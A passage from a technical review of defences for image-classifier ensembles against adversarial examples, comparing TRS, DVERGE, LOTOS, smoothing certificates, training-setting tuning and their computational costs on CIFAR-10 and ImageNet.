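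Zhuolin Yang and colleagues restrict the theory to "low risk", or accurate, classifiers, which is more demanding than it sounds. An ℓ_min of 4 means that neither model ever gives a wrong label more than a 1.8% probability. A single clean picture that either model confidently misclassifies brings ℓ_min close to zero and makes the denominator negative. Smoothing can also raise the average losses in the numerator, since smoothed models are often less accurate. The TRS ensemble classified 86.7% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 94.1% for an ordinary ensemble.

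The theorem is therefore a reason to try training for both properties, but it can't certify the models that result. Zhuolin Yang and colleagues also proved a lower bound on transfer, which has roughly this form:

Pr(transfer) ≥ C − k√(1 − S′)

Here S′ is the smallest cosine between the two gradients, and C and k are positive numbers that depend on the models and the attack. Smoother models have a larger C and a smaller k, so if their gradients stay similar, the guaranteed rate of transfer goes up. Smoothing the models without separating their gradients could therefore make transferred attacks more successful.

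### What TRS penalises

For each pair of members F and G, TRS adds this penalty to the training loss:

λₐ·|cos(g_F(x), g_G(x))| + λ_b · max over ‖x̂ − x‖∞ ≤ r of ( ‖g_F(x̂)‖ + ‖g_G(x̂)‖ )

Here g_F(x) is the gradient of F's loss at x, λₐ and λ_b weight the two terms, and r is the size of the neighbourhood. Training averages the penalty over all pairs and adds it to the members' average loss on clean pictures. This combined loss does not train the members to classify attacked pictures correctly.

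The first term uses the absolute value of the cosine because the lowest possible cosine is −1, where the gradients point in opposite directions. Any small change to the picture that helps one member would then hurt the other, and Zhuolin Yang and colleagues worried that this would make the members contradict each other. With the absolute value, the term is lowest when the gradients are at right angles. This gives up some protection, since opposed gradients would lower the theorem's bound further, but large ensembles lose little because their gradients cannot all strongly oppose one another.

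Computing the second term involves a search for the point near the picture where the gradients are longest. The search takes six gradient steps, and its radius grows steadily during training. This addresses the main weakness of the oldest gradient penalties, which is that they act only at the picture itself.

The theory is about β, but training penalises the size of the gradient. Zhuolin Yang and colleagues considered β too hard to penalise directly. They argue that shrinking the gradients also tends to shrink the network's weights, which limits how fast its gradients can change. However, a loss can have large gradients without a large β.

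The substitution may be better than the theory suggests. If no gradient in the neighbourhood is longer than m, a perturbation δ that stays inside the neighbourhood cannot raise the loss by more than m‖δ‖. This bound holds for any curvature and any direction of the other members' gradients, but it depends on the search finding the longest gradient.

### How much each part contributes

Zhuolin Yang and colleagues trained ensembles of ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10 and attacked each whole ensemble with full access to its weights. They compared TRS with six earlier methods, of which DVERGE, by Yang and colleagues, was the strongest. They also trained two reduced versions of TRS. One had only the similarity term, and the other combined it with a gradient penalty at the picture alone. These are the accuracies under FGSM and 50-step PGD:

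| Training | FGSM, ε = 0.02 | PGD, ε = 0.01 | PGD, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 58.8% | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| GAL | 19.2% | 8.3% | 0.6% |
| DVERGE | 63.8% | 37.1% | 10.5% |
| Similarity term only | 56.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Similarity term and penalty at the picture | 35.8% | 15.7% | 0.5% |
| TRS | 44.2% | 50.5% | 15.1% |

With the similarity term alone, the ensemble beat TRS under FGSM but misclassified every image under PGD at half the perturbation size. Separating the gradients at the clean image sent a single-step attack in the wrong direction but did not stop a longer one. Searching the neighbourhood of each image raised accuracy from 15.7% to 50.5%, so most of TRS's gain over a simple gradient penalty came from that search.

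The opposite experiment, which used the smoothness term alone, gives less support to the idea of diversity. At ε = 0.02, that ensemble kept 13.8% accuracy under PGD, only 1.3 points less than full TRS. Adding the similarity term raised accuracy by 2.2 points under a momentum attack. It helped more against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which weighs the perturbation's size against its success instead of using a fixed budget, raising accuracy from 43.0% to 58.1%. On MNIST, with a PGD budget of 0.15, smoothness alone gave 80.7% and both terms together gave 85.1%. Zhuolin Yang and colleagues describe both terms as critical but acknowledge that smoothness contributes more. Under PGD, smoothness provides nearly all of the benefit, much as the theorem's bound would suggest.

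These budgets are small compared with the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, which is three times the one at which TRS kept half its accuracy. TRS lost 35 points when the budget doubled from 0.01 to 0.02, so it probably has little white-box robustness left at 0.031. The adversarially trained ensemble in DVERGE's evaluation kept 48.2% at a budget of 0.03.

Zhuolin Yang and colleagues also combined TRS with adversarial training, this time counting only pictures that the ensemble classified correctly before the attack. Under PGD at ε = 0.02, the ensemble still classified 76.1% of these correctly with adversarial training alone, 76.6% with both methods, and about 17% with TRS alone. At ε = 0.01, adding TRS to adversarial training gained 2.3 points. TRS can add a little to adversarial training on CIFAR-10, but it is a poor replacement for it if white-box robustness matters.

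### Attacks from outside the ensemble

TRS did better against transferred attacks. In this test, the attacker computed 50-step PGD on three ordinary ensembles with three, five and eight members. Three random starts and two versions of the loss gave 18 attempts per picture, and one success was enough. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Budget | GAL | DVERGE | TRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74.6% | 83.3% | 82.3% |
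| 0.03 | 39.1% | 49.8% | 65.8% |
| 0.05 | 11.3% | 14.4% | 45.5% |
| 0.07 | 2.1% | 0.8% | 26.7% |

DVERGE was slightly more accurate at the smallest budget, but TRS lost accuracy much more slowly as the budget grew. This is expected if the losses of TRS's members rise slowly in every direction.

Against three attacks designed to transfer well, including the diverse-input attack, TRS kept between 45.1% and 50.0% accuracy at a budget of 0.05, and DVERGE kept between 32.4% and 38.3%. DVERGE's figures are more than twice its 14.4% in the table, so these attacks were weaker in practice than plain PGD with 18 attempts. This may be because they used one source ensemble instead of three.

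All the source models in these tests had ordinary training. In PubDef's evaluation, where half the sources were robust, TRS kept only 30.1% accuracy at 8/255. Zhuolin Yang and colleagues did not report a test in which the attacker trains a copy of the TRS ensemble. That kind of test halved the accuracy of an eight-member DVERGE ensemble under transferred attacks.

Attacks on one TRS member rarely fooled another. At a budget of 0.04 on CIFAR-10, only DVERGE and TRS had low transfer rates between members, while GAL's stayed high. Zhuolin Yang and colleagues attribute GAL's high rates to its lack of smoothness. This fits the theory, but GAL also differs from TRS in allowing opposed gradients. TRS members were still vulnerable to direct attacks, and in the white-box tests an attack on the whole ensemble usually succeeded at a budget of 0.02.

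### Later tests of TRS

Zhuolin Yang and colleagues checked whether PGD had run for long enough. Increasing the number of steps from 50 to 1,000 lowered TRS's accuracy by only 0.3 points at ε = 0.01 and 0.6 points at ε = 0.02. But extra steps do not help if the attack is moving in the wrong direction, which separated gradients can cause.

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) studies ensembles that choose one member at random for each input instead of averaging their outputs. Researchers usually attack such an ensemble by running PGD on the members' average loss. Suppose two members have gradients at right angles, and a step of length 1 along either gradient makes that member wrong. With a perturbation budget of 1.2, PGD splits the step between them and moves only 0.85 along each gradient, which makes neither member wrong. A step of 1.2 along one gradient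 would make that member wrong, so the ensemble would be wrong half the time. Accuracy measured with PGD would be 100%, when the true figure is at most 50%.

Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that PGD can miss adversarial examples in this way even when all the members are linear. Their attack, ARC, adjusts the perturbation to fool each member in turn and keeps each change only if the ensemble's average accuracy does not rise. If the members are linear and all classify the clean picture correctly, ARC is guaranteed to find an adversarial example whenever one exists within the budget.

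They then trained a TRS ensemble with the released code and chose its members at random. ARC was far more successful than PGD against this ensemble, and none of the members was robust on its own. The original ensemble combined its members' outputs, so these results do not directly contradict the original ones, but they make it doubtful that random selection would turn TRS's varied gradients into robustness.

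*MORA* (2022) tested defences, including TRS, that combine the outputs of an ensemble's members. It similarly attributes the poor performance of ordinary attacks to differences between the members' gradients, which can make an attack that simply adds them up very inefficient. The MORA attack instead changes the weight of each member's gradient. All the defences were less robust than earlier attacks had suggested, and most fell to 0% accuracy or close to it on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.02. TRS's reported 15.1% accuracy at that budget is therefore probably too high.

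### A certificate for the whole ensemble

No one can measure S, B and β over every possible picture, so TRS has no guarantee for any particular picture. *CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) combines an ensemble with randomised smoothing, which does provide a guarantee. Its smoothing comes from averaging predictions over random noise, and it does not penalise the members' gradients.

CEAR makes its members differ by varying their training. Each trains on images with added Gaussian noise, whose standard deviation varies at random between 0.5 and 1.5 times a base value. The members also learn to match a teacher network's probabilities instead of the plain labels. The teacher's "temperature", which controls how evenly it spreads probability across labels, ranges from 2 to 6. At test time, the ensemble combines its five members either by giving more weight to those with higher certified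 accuracy or by taking the geometric median, the set of probabilities with the smallest total distance to the members' own. The median limits the influence of a few badly wrong members.

The certificate applies to one picture at a time:

1. Make many copies of the picture, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and let the ensemble classify them.
2. Take the label that it returns most often.
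3. Classify another set of noisy copies and use the results to compute p, a cautious lower estimate of how often the ensemble returns that label.
4. If p is more than ½, certify the label within the radius R below. Otherwise, give no answer.

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, then R = 0.64. The formula works because random noise smooths out sharp changes, so the probability of each label can change only gradually as the picture changes. This limit holds for any network, unlike TRS's β, which training can only try to reduce.

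No perturbation within the radius can change the most likely label under noise, whether the perturbation comes from a white-box attack, a query attack or another model. The guarantee is statistical because p is an estimate, with a small, chosen probability of being too high. It covers only the label that wins the vote over many noisy copies. It does not extend to the output of one pass through the ensemble or to the predictions of individual members. The label may still be wrong, so Sadig and colleagues report certified accuracy, the share of pictures with a correct label and a radius of at least R.

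They compared CEAR with smoothing on one network and with SWEEN, an earlier method that smooths a weighted ensemble. These are the certified accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Method | σ = 0.25, R = 0.5 | σ = 1, R = 1 | σ = 1, R = 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 37% | 11% | 3% |
| SWEEN | 46% | 16% | 6% |
| CEAR, same noise, median | 51% | 16% | 8% |
| CEAR, same noise, weighted | 47% | 15% | 6% |
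| CEAR, varied noise, median | 45% | 18% | 10% |
| CEAR, varied noise, weighted | 49% | 20% | 10% |

A radius of 0.5 covers any attack that changes each pixel value by up to 0.009. CEAR's certified accuracy at that radius is 51%, close to TRS's 50.5% under PGD at 0.01, but a better attack cannot lower CEAR's figure. Covering the usual budget of 8/255 takes a radius of about 1.74, and at 1.75 the best versions certified only 10% of pictures. With σ = 1, certified accuracy was at most 47% even at a radius of zero. The true accuracy under attack may be higher than these figures, because a picture without a certificate may still withstand attack.

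Varying the noise between members helped at the larger radii, but at the smallest radius it lowered accuracy by 6 points with the median and raised it by 2 with weighted voting. The certificate works the same way for an ensemble of identical members or a single network, so diversity can help only by raising p.

Sadig and colleagues measured transfer separately, by attacking one member at a time and recording how often the attacks succeeded across the ensemble. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 on CIFAR-10, the success rate was 60.1% for SWEEN, 48.3% for CEAR with the same noise and the median, and 46.0% for CEAR with varied noise and weighted voting. The certificate does not cover these rates. Sadig and colleagues used three of AutoAttack's four attacks and left out Square, the only one that needs no gradients. Because CEAR adds noise at test time partly to obscure its gradients, leaving out Square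 may have made the measured success rates too low.

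## When smoothing makes attacks transfer better

TRS penalises large gradients because a flatter loss limits how much any attack can raise it. But smoothness can also help the attacker, depending on which model is smooth. A smooth source model tends to produce attacks that transfer well, and smooth members of one ensemble can share weaknesses. If ordinary training settings make a target model slightly smoother, it can become easier to fool with a transferred attack but harder with a query attack.

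### A smooth source

If the source's loss is β-smooth, moving the picture by a distance r changes the source's gradient by at most βr. Suppose the gradient has length 1 and the attack moves the picture by 0.5. With β = 0.2, the gradient changes by at most 0.1, so it turns by less than 6 degrees and the later steps continue in almost the same direction. With β = 4, the gradient can change by 2, which is enough to reverse it. The later steps may then follow bends in the source's loss that other models do not share.

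The same reasoning applies to the whole perturbation. Suppose δ must raise the source's loss by G to fool it. The slope contributes g·δ and the curvature at most ½β‖δ‖², so:

g·δ ≥ G − ½β‖δ‖²

If fooling the source requires a loss increase of G = 1 and the perturbation δ has length 0.5, the slope must contribute at least 0.95 when β = 0.4. When β = 8, curvature could supply the whole increase, and δ would not have to follow the gradient. A target with a similar gradient has a similar slope along δ, but its curvature may differ.

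Yechao Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, adapted TRS's lower bound on transfer to make this point about the source. (They are a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who wrote *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*.) They wanted to explain why attacks transfer better from a source adversarially trained with a small budget than from an ordinary source, but transfer worse when the budget is larger. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) had already used slightly robust sources for attacks that aim at a particular wrong label.

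They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50s on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a range of budgets, then measured the curvature around the images and the cosine similarity between each source's gradient and those of ordinary target models. Small budgets reduced the curvature sharply but the cosine similarity only gradually. Larger budgets barely reduced the curvature further, while the similarity kept falling. This may also be why the heavily defended sources in Fenaux and colleagues' tests fooled so few undefended models.

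Yechao Zhang and colleagues suspect that the cosine falls because adversarial training changes the data, so the network learns different gradients from one trained on ordinary pictures. To test this, they altered the training data in other ways, including label smoothing and mixup, which blends pairs of pictures and their labels. Both lowered the cosine substantially. Label smoothing also made the loss smoother, but attacks made using the label-smoothed network still transferred worse than those made using an ordinary network.

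They then tried smoothing methods that leave the data alone. These are the success rates of PGD attacks on undefended targets, with a budget of 8/255:

| Training of the source | CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | ImageNette, VGG-16 | ImageNette, MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.4% | 93.0% | 28.7% | 18.3% |
| Mild label smoothing | 44.8% | 61.8% | 13.2% | 9.5% |
| Adversarial | 82.7% | 92.2% | 52.1% | 59.3% |
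| Input gradient penalty | 93.2% | 96.9% | 62.5% | 65.2% |
| SAM | 94.1% | 99.6% | 58.7% | 42.3% |
| SAM with a Jacobian penalty | 96.6% | 99.9% | 76.6% | 73.1% |

The Jacobian penalty limits how fast the network's scores change with the input. Attacks from adversarially trained sources transferred better than attacks from ordinary ones in three of the four columns. Gradient penalties did better than adversarial training in every column, and adding SAM to a gradient penalty improved transfer further.

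SAM, which trains for a flat loss around the weights, smoothed the loss around the inputs less than the input penalties did, but its gradients aligned better with those of most other models. It beat the input gradient penalty in 11 of 12 untargeted tests on CIFAR-10 and lost to it in 11 of 12 on ImageNette, so smoothness alone does not determine which model is the better source of transferred attacks. The evidence for a trade-off between smoothness and alignment is correlational, because each training method changed both at once.

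Most tests of the defences in earlier sections used ordinary source models. An attacker who trained a smoother source model could do better with the same attack algorithm. However, the targets in this table had no defence, and the gains might be smaller against defended ones.

### Similarity without curvature

Linear models isolate the effect of similarity because the gradient of a linear model's score is the same everywhere. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives exactly how an attack on one linear model affects another. A Rashomon set consists of the models that perform almost as well as the best one on the same data.

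Let ŵ be the weights of the best model, w those of another, and y the correct label, either 1 or −1. A model is correct when its margin, y·wᵀx, is positive. The strongest attack of Euclidean length ε on ŵ moves the input straight against its weights:

x′ = x − ε·y·ŵ/‖ŵ‖

Substituting x′ into the other model's margin gives:

y·wᵀx′ = y·wᵀx − ε‖w‖·cos(w, ŵ)

If w has length 1 and ε is 0.5, the attack reduces the margin by 0.45 for a model with a cosine of 0.9 and by 0.1 for one with a cosine of 0.2. With exponential loss, this multiplies their losses by 1.57 and 1.11. The attack has no effect on a model with a cosine of 0. Hsu and colleagues also proved that, once the attack is strong enough, the less similar of two models always has the lower loss, even if it was worse on clean data.

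Decision trees have no gradients to compare, so for trees they used the share of inputs on which two models disagree. The error rates of two models on a set of attacked inputs can differ by at most this share, so if the attacked model fails often, a model that rarely disagrees with it must too. Disagreement does not guarantee safety, because both models can choose different wrong labels when there are more than two labels, or the second can be wrong where the first is right. In their experiments, trees that disagreed more with the best tree on clean data tended to be more accurate on attacks against it.

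They propose responding to an attack by replacing the compromised model with a different one from the set. In their tests, however, someone who saw more of these varied models could reconstruct the training data more accurately.

### Smooth members of one ensemble

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *LOTOS*, studied the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a model's output changes. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if:

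‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′

L limits steepness, whereas β limits how fast the steepness changes. Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix, and the matrix's spectral norm is the most it can stretch any input. Multiplying the layers' norms together gives an upper limit on L for the whole network. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues clipped every layer's norm to a chosen value, such as 1, during training.

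As they lowered this value, individual ResNet-18s became more robust, but attacks on one member transferred to the others more often. They suggest that clipping leaves each network fewer ways to fit the data, so the members end up more alike. They also proved that a lower L brings two models' average losses on attacked images closer. This doesn't establish that transfer rises, since the losses could be close because both are low.

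The transfer rate here counts only attacks that fool the first member of the ensemble. Suppose an attack fools one member on 90% of pictures, and 60% of these also fool a second, so both fail on 54%. If clipping changes the figures to 40% and 80%, both fail on only 32%, so the pair is safer even though the transfer rate has risen. Some of the rise could also be a selection effect, if the attacks that still succeed are mostly on pictures that are difficult for every model.

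LOTOS tries to keep the benefit of clipping while making the members respond to different directions. For matching layers with matrices A and B, let v_A and v_B be the input directions that each stretches the most. Training adds this penalty:

max(0, ‖A·v_B‖ − m) + max(0, ‖B·v_A‖ − m)

Output lengths up to m incur no penalty. Suppose m is 0.5 and both layers scale the first of two directions by 1. Each term is then 0.5, and the penalty is 1. Now suppose training changes B so that it scales the first direction by only 0.3 and the second by 1, while A scales the second by 0.2. The penalty falls to zero. A change along the first direction now passes through A at full strength but through B at 30%.

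The penalty could in principle cover several of a layer's directions. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues proved that, for a simplified convolutional layer with one channel, separating the top direction also limits the overlap in the next few. In practice, covering 15 directions instead of one lowered transfer by less than a percentage point, and covering 20 made training worse. Applying the penalty only to the first layer worked about as well as applying it to every layer. Using only the first layer also lets an ensemble mix architectures, since every model's first layer receives the same kind of input.

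The clearest results come from networks without batch normalisation, a standard component that makes clipping less exact. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 under 50-step PGD attacks transferred from separately trained models:

| Training | One model | Three members | Nine members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.1% | 16.4% | 17.0% |
| Clipped | 26.2% | 26.4% | 27.5% |
| LOTOS | – | 32.2% | 45.1% |

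Without LOTOS, extra members barely helped ensembles of either clipped or ordinary networks, so the table does not show that clipping removes any benefit of an ensemble. Clipping raised accuracy by about 10 points at every ensemble size.

With batch normalisation, LOTOS added much less. A three-member ResNet-18 ensemble had 30.3% accuracy with ordinary training, 35.2% with clipping and 36.3% with LOTOS. Clipping therefore accounted for 4.9 of the 6 points the paper reports as LOTOS's improvement. The remaining 1.1 points are not much larger than the variation between runs.

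Combining LOTOS with TRS raised accuracy under attack from 30.8% to 41.5% on CIFAR-10, and about half of this gain came from clipping. TRS alone did no better than ordinary training here, and its clean accuracy was 94.4%, compared with 86.7% in the original TRS experiments. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues used default settings, so TRS's penalties may have been too weak to have much effect. On CIFAR-100, the combination gained 8.4 points under attack and lost 6 points of clean accuracy. For adversarially trained ensembles, LOTOS added only 1.6 points with ResNet-18s and 3.1 with another architecture.

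All these accuracies are for attacks from outside the ensemble. Each white-box attack targeted a single member, so these attacks do not measure how well LOTOS would resist an attack on all members together.

### A smoother or rougher target

A defender also affects a target's smoothness through ordinary training settings. Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, varied four settings of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure. Each update is:

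v ← μv + ∇L + λθ

θ ← θ − ηv

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, averaged over a batch of B images. The learning rate η sets the step size, the momentum μ carries over part of the previous step, and the weight decay λ pulls the weights towards zero.

A large learning rate keeps training out of narrow valleys in the loss. In a valley with curvature h, a step with learning rate η and no momentum multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηh. If h is more than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last. Training with η = 0.1 therefore cannot settle where the curvature is above 20. With η = 0.001, the limit rises to 2,000. Smaller batches make the steps noisier, which also steers training toward wide valleys. Weight decay has been linked to smaller slopes around the inputs.

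Flatness in the weights partly carries over to the inputs. When Zimmer and Karame lowered the learning rate, curvature around CIFAR-10 images increased, and the median cosine between the target's gradient and that of a source trained at a learning rate of 0.1 fell from about 0.25 to nearly zero.

These changes affect query attacks and transferred attacks differently. A query attack searches around the target itself, so it benefits when higher curvature brings the nearest error closer. A transferred attack uses a direction chosen on other models. It may miss errors close to the picture on a rough target, because they can lie in directions that an attacker would not find using a smooth source.

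They tested ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The transferred attack used ten source models of various architectures, all trained with default settings, and searched for flat regions where their losses were high. The query attack was Square, limited to 500 queries. The table gives accuracies for a single network and for an ensemble of three, each trained on a separate third of the data:

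| Learning rate | Single: clean | Single: transferred | Single: query | Three: clean | Three: transferred | Three: query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (default) | 95% | 0% | 26% | 92% | 7% | 48% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% | 90% | 30% | 36% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% | 83% | 66% | 32% |
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% | 75% | 62% | 20% |

Zimmer and Karame report gains of up to 64% against transferred attacks and 28% against query attacks. These appear to be percentage-point differences between the best and worst learning rates for the three-network ensemble. Compared with the default learning rate, the best rate gained 59 points against transferred attacks but nothing against query attacks, for which the default was already the best.

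Larger batches had a similar effect to lower learning rates. For a single network, raising batch size from 128 to 2,048 raised accuracy under transferred attacks from 0% to 27% but lowered it under query attacks from 34% to 28%. Reducing weight decay also helped against transferred attacks, though unevenly. Momentum made little difference to a single network, but lowering it from 0.9 to 0.8 raised the three-network ensemble's accuracy under transferred attacks from 7% to 24%.

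Splitting the data improved robustness to transferred attacks even without tuning. At the default learning rate, seven networks trained on separate sevenths of the data kept 63% accuracy under these attacks, while seven trained on all of it kept 0%. Their accuracies under query attacks were almost equal, at 41% and 40%. Splitting the data lowered clean accuracy by 10 percentage points.

The effect was much weaker on ImageNet. Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.002 raised accuracy under transferred attacks from 11% to 21%, but lowered clean accuracy from 69% to 56% and accuracy under query attacks from 34% to 23%.

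### A compromise between the two attacks

Zimmer and Karame then used a genetic algorithm to search for settings that work against both attacks. It tried 100 combinations for each type and size of model, looking for high clean accuracy and a high score on whichever attack did more damage. These are the results for the settings they recommend, with the average over all the settings in the earlier tests in brackets:

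| Model | Clean | Transferred | Query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 87% (92%) | 51% (8%) | 30% (28%) |
| Seven networks, all the data | 90% (94%) | 47% (7%) | 46% (42%) |
| Five networks, data split evenly | 87% (86%) | 62% (43%) | 44% (39%) |
| Three networks, data split unevenly | 90% (86%) | 51% (32%) | 47% (37%) |

Most of the improvement was against transferred attacks. No single training recipe emerged, as the recommended single network used a learning rate of 0.13 and a batch size of 1,024, while the five-network ensemble used 0.0017 and 32.

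Adversarial training still did better against both attacks. The adversarially trained model had 86% clean accuracy, 69% accuracy under the transferred attack and 68% under the query attack. Since adversarial training also makes a model smoother, a model does not always need a rough loss to resist transferred attacks. An adversarially trained model resists them because no small perturbation raises its loss much, while a rough model resists them only if the attacker chooses the wrong direction.

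The choice of source models therefore matters. All ten used default settings, so the tests do not cover an attacker who guesses that the defender has changed those settings and trains source models to match. A similar attacker did well against DVERGE.

### Whether the TRS bound still holds

None of these results contradicts the TRS bound. Its lower limit on transfer implies that attacks can transfer better when models are smoother, if their gradients stay similar, and the results for smooth sources fit this. LOTOS measures how often attacks that fool one member also fool another, while the bound concerns how often both models fail, and the two rates can move in opposite directions.

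The results for rough targets are harder to reconcile with the theory. Zimmer and Karame gave each model its own gradient limit and smoothness in the upper bound, and argued that a less smooth target lowers the bound. In their formula, though, more curvature in the target raises the bound unless the gradients become different enough to compensate. In the invented example from the previous section, two models with aligned gradients and a curvature of 1 had a bound of 5.7%. If the gradients were instead at right angles and the target's curvature were 5, the bound would rise to 7.2%.

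The experiments are still consistent with the bound, because an upper bound can rise while actual transfer falls. They also fall outside its assumptions of small perturbations and almost perfectly accurate models, since the budget was 8/255 and the networks misclassified at least 4% of clean pictures. For models and budgets like these, a defender cannot tell from the bound whether a little more smoothness will reduce or increase transfer.

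## What the methods cost in accuracy and computation

Training times from different papers are hard to compare because the hardware, network and number of epochs vary. Counting passes through the network avoids part of this problem. A forward pass computes the outputs for a batch of images, and a backward pass computes gradients from the loss. Ordinary training uses one of each per update, which counts as two passes if they take roughly the same time.

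### Passes per update

A k-step PGD attack adds k forward and k backward passes to the two passes of the update itself, for a total of 2k + 2. Single-step adversarial training is the case k = 1, which takes four passes.

Ensemble adversarial training also takes four passes per batch if it computes its attacks during training. But the static models never change, so a defender can compute their gradients once and store them. Tramèr and colleagues point out that with n sources, including the model in training, only one batch in n then needs a new attack gradient. The average is then 2 + 2/n passes per batch.

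Counting gradients understates the computation that input-gradient penalties require, because updating the weights means backpropagating through both the forward and the backward pass that produced each gradient. CURE computes gradients at two points, which takes four passes, and then backpropagates through all four. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* compares CURE's two backward passes with about ten for a strong attack, a fivefold reduction. The reduction is less than threefold when every pass is counted.

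The next table works these counts out from each method's formula, for an attack on every picture in the batch:

| Training of one network | Passes per update | With k = 10 | Relative to ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Single-step adversarial | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| k-step PGD | 2k + 2 | 22 | 11 |
| Ensemble adversarial, nothing stored | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Ensemble adversarial, two static models, stored gradients | 2 + 2/3 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
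| CURE | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| GradAlign | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| LLR with k search steps | 2k + 6 | 26 | 13 |

LLR takes more computation than PGD training with the same number of steps, so it saves computation only when a short search is enough. On ImageNet, LLR used two search steps, which take 10 passes, while the 30-step adversarial training it was compared with takes 62. Its best CIFAR-10 result used 15 steps, which take 36 passes, more than ten-step PGD takes.

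For an ensemble of N members, comparing gradients is cheap. Each member computes its gradient once, and every pair then needs only a dot product. The cost rises steeply when each pair needs its own search, or when each member trains on pictures from all the others:

| Training of an ensemble | Passes per update | With k = 10, N = 3 | Relative to ordinary ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2N | 6 | 1 |
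| GAL | 4N | 12 | 2 |
| k-step PGD on the whole ensemble | 2N(k + 1) | 66 | 11 |
| DVERGE | 2kN + N + 2N(N − 1) | 75 | 12.5 |
| TRS | 4N + 4N(N − 1)(k + 1) | 276 | 46 |

DVERGE's computation figure is an upper limit, because its attack can stop at a middle layer instead of running through the whole network. Even so, DVERGE has no clear computational advantage over adversarial training of the same ensemble.

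The TRS formula assumes that the loss is computed as written, with a separate search for each of the N(N − 1)/2 pairs. Each search step differentiates the gradients of two members. TRS used six steps, so three members need 180 passes and eight need 1,600, which is 100 times as many as an ordinary eight-member ensemble needs. Sharing one search point among all members would reduce the three-member count to 96. *TRS* describes the method as lightweight and its training as efficient. That description is hard to reconcile with these counts unless the implementation takes a shortcut such as sharing the search point.

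Sitawarin and colleagues wanted to compare PubDef with DVERGE and TRS on ImageNet but lacked the resources to train either, because both combine several models with adversarial training.

### How much fine-tuning saves

CURE also reduces computation by starting from a network that has already had ordinary training and running for only 20 epochs. If the ordinary training took 200 epochs, the number PubDef used on CIFAR-10, each training image would go through 400 passes before CURE and 160 during it. The total of 560 compares with 4,400 for ten-step adversarial training from scratch for 200 epochs.

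Adversarial training can also start from a trained network. Twenty epochs at 22 passes each would bring the total to 840, so most of the saving comes from fine-tuning rather than the curvature penalty. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested their adversarially fine-tuned network at a budget of 4/255 and CURE at 8/255, so their results don't show how the two would compare at the same budget.

### Why ensemble adversarial training was slow

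Ensemble adversarial training with stored gradients should, in theory, need the least computation of the defences in the first table. The two Inception v3 networks took 280 epochs to converge, compared with 187 for Kurakin's single-step model. Tramèr and colleagues give two reasons for the slower convergence. Attacks from other models are harder to learn from, since the network can't weaken them by distorting its own loss. The training batches were also smaller. Because the gradients were not stored, each of the 50 machines had to hold all the static models in memory beside the one in training, so the team cut the batch on each machine from 32 images to 16.

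The smaller batches tripled the number of updates, from 150,000 to 450,000. Tramèr and colleagues did not test the effects of the attacks and the batch size separately, so it isn't clear how many of the extra epochs were due to each.

Storing the gradients might not have reduced the computation for ensemble training below that of single-step training. Both methods attacked only half of each batch, so single-step training took three passes per picture per epoch, or 561 over 187 epochs. Ensemble training with two static models and stored gradients would take 2⅓ passes per picture per epoch, or 653 over 280 epochs. To match single-step training, it would have had to converge within about 240 epochs, which it might have done with room for the full batch size.

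The larger network slowed down much less. Inception ResNet v2 trained for 175 epochs, and a baseline version converges at around 160.

### Generating and storing attacks

PubDef generates all its attacks before training. Sitawarin and colleagues say that ordinary adversarial training takes 5 to 10 times longer because it generates attacks inside the training loop, and that PubDef is much faster. They don't report training time in hours for either method.

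A count of passes on CIFAR-10 supports the claim if it leaves out generating the attacks. PubDef's best method there trains on each clean picture and one stored attacked copy, which takes four passes per picture per epoch, compared with 22 for ten-step PGD. Four sources and four versions of each attack make 16 attacked copies of every picture. At ten steps each, generating them takes 320 passes, or 1.6 per epoch over 200 epochs. Including these raises PubDef's total to 5.6 passes and reduces its advantage from 5.5 times to about four.

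The advantage is even smaller on ImageNet. The computation for the attacks is spread over only 50 epochs of training, and the best-scoring versions train on all three sources at once, which takes eight passes. The attacks add the equivalent of 4.8 passes, for a total of 12.8, so ten-step PGD would take only 1.7 times as much computation. These figures assume that a pass through a source takes as much computation as a pass through the target. But some of the public CIFAR-10 models are WideResNet-70-16s, which are about twice as deep and 1.6 times as wide as PubDef's WideResNet-34-10, so each pass through one of them takes roughly five times the computation.

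The defender generates the attacks only once, can do so in parallel, and can reuse them in every later training run, so tuning doesn't require generating them again. Sitawarin and colleagues tried several learning rates and weight decays and found that these hardly affected the results. They consider PubDef no more sensitive to such choices than ordinary training, and less sensitive than adversarial training.

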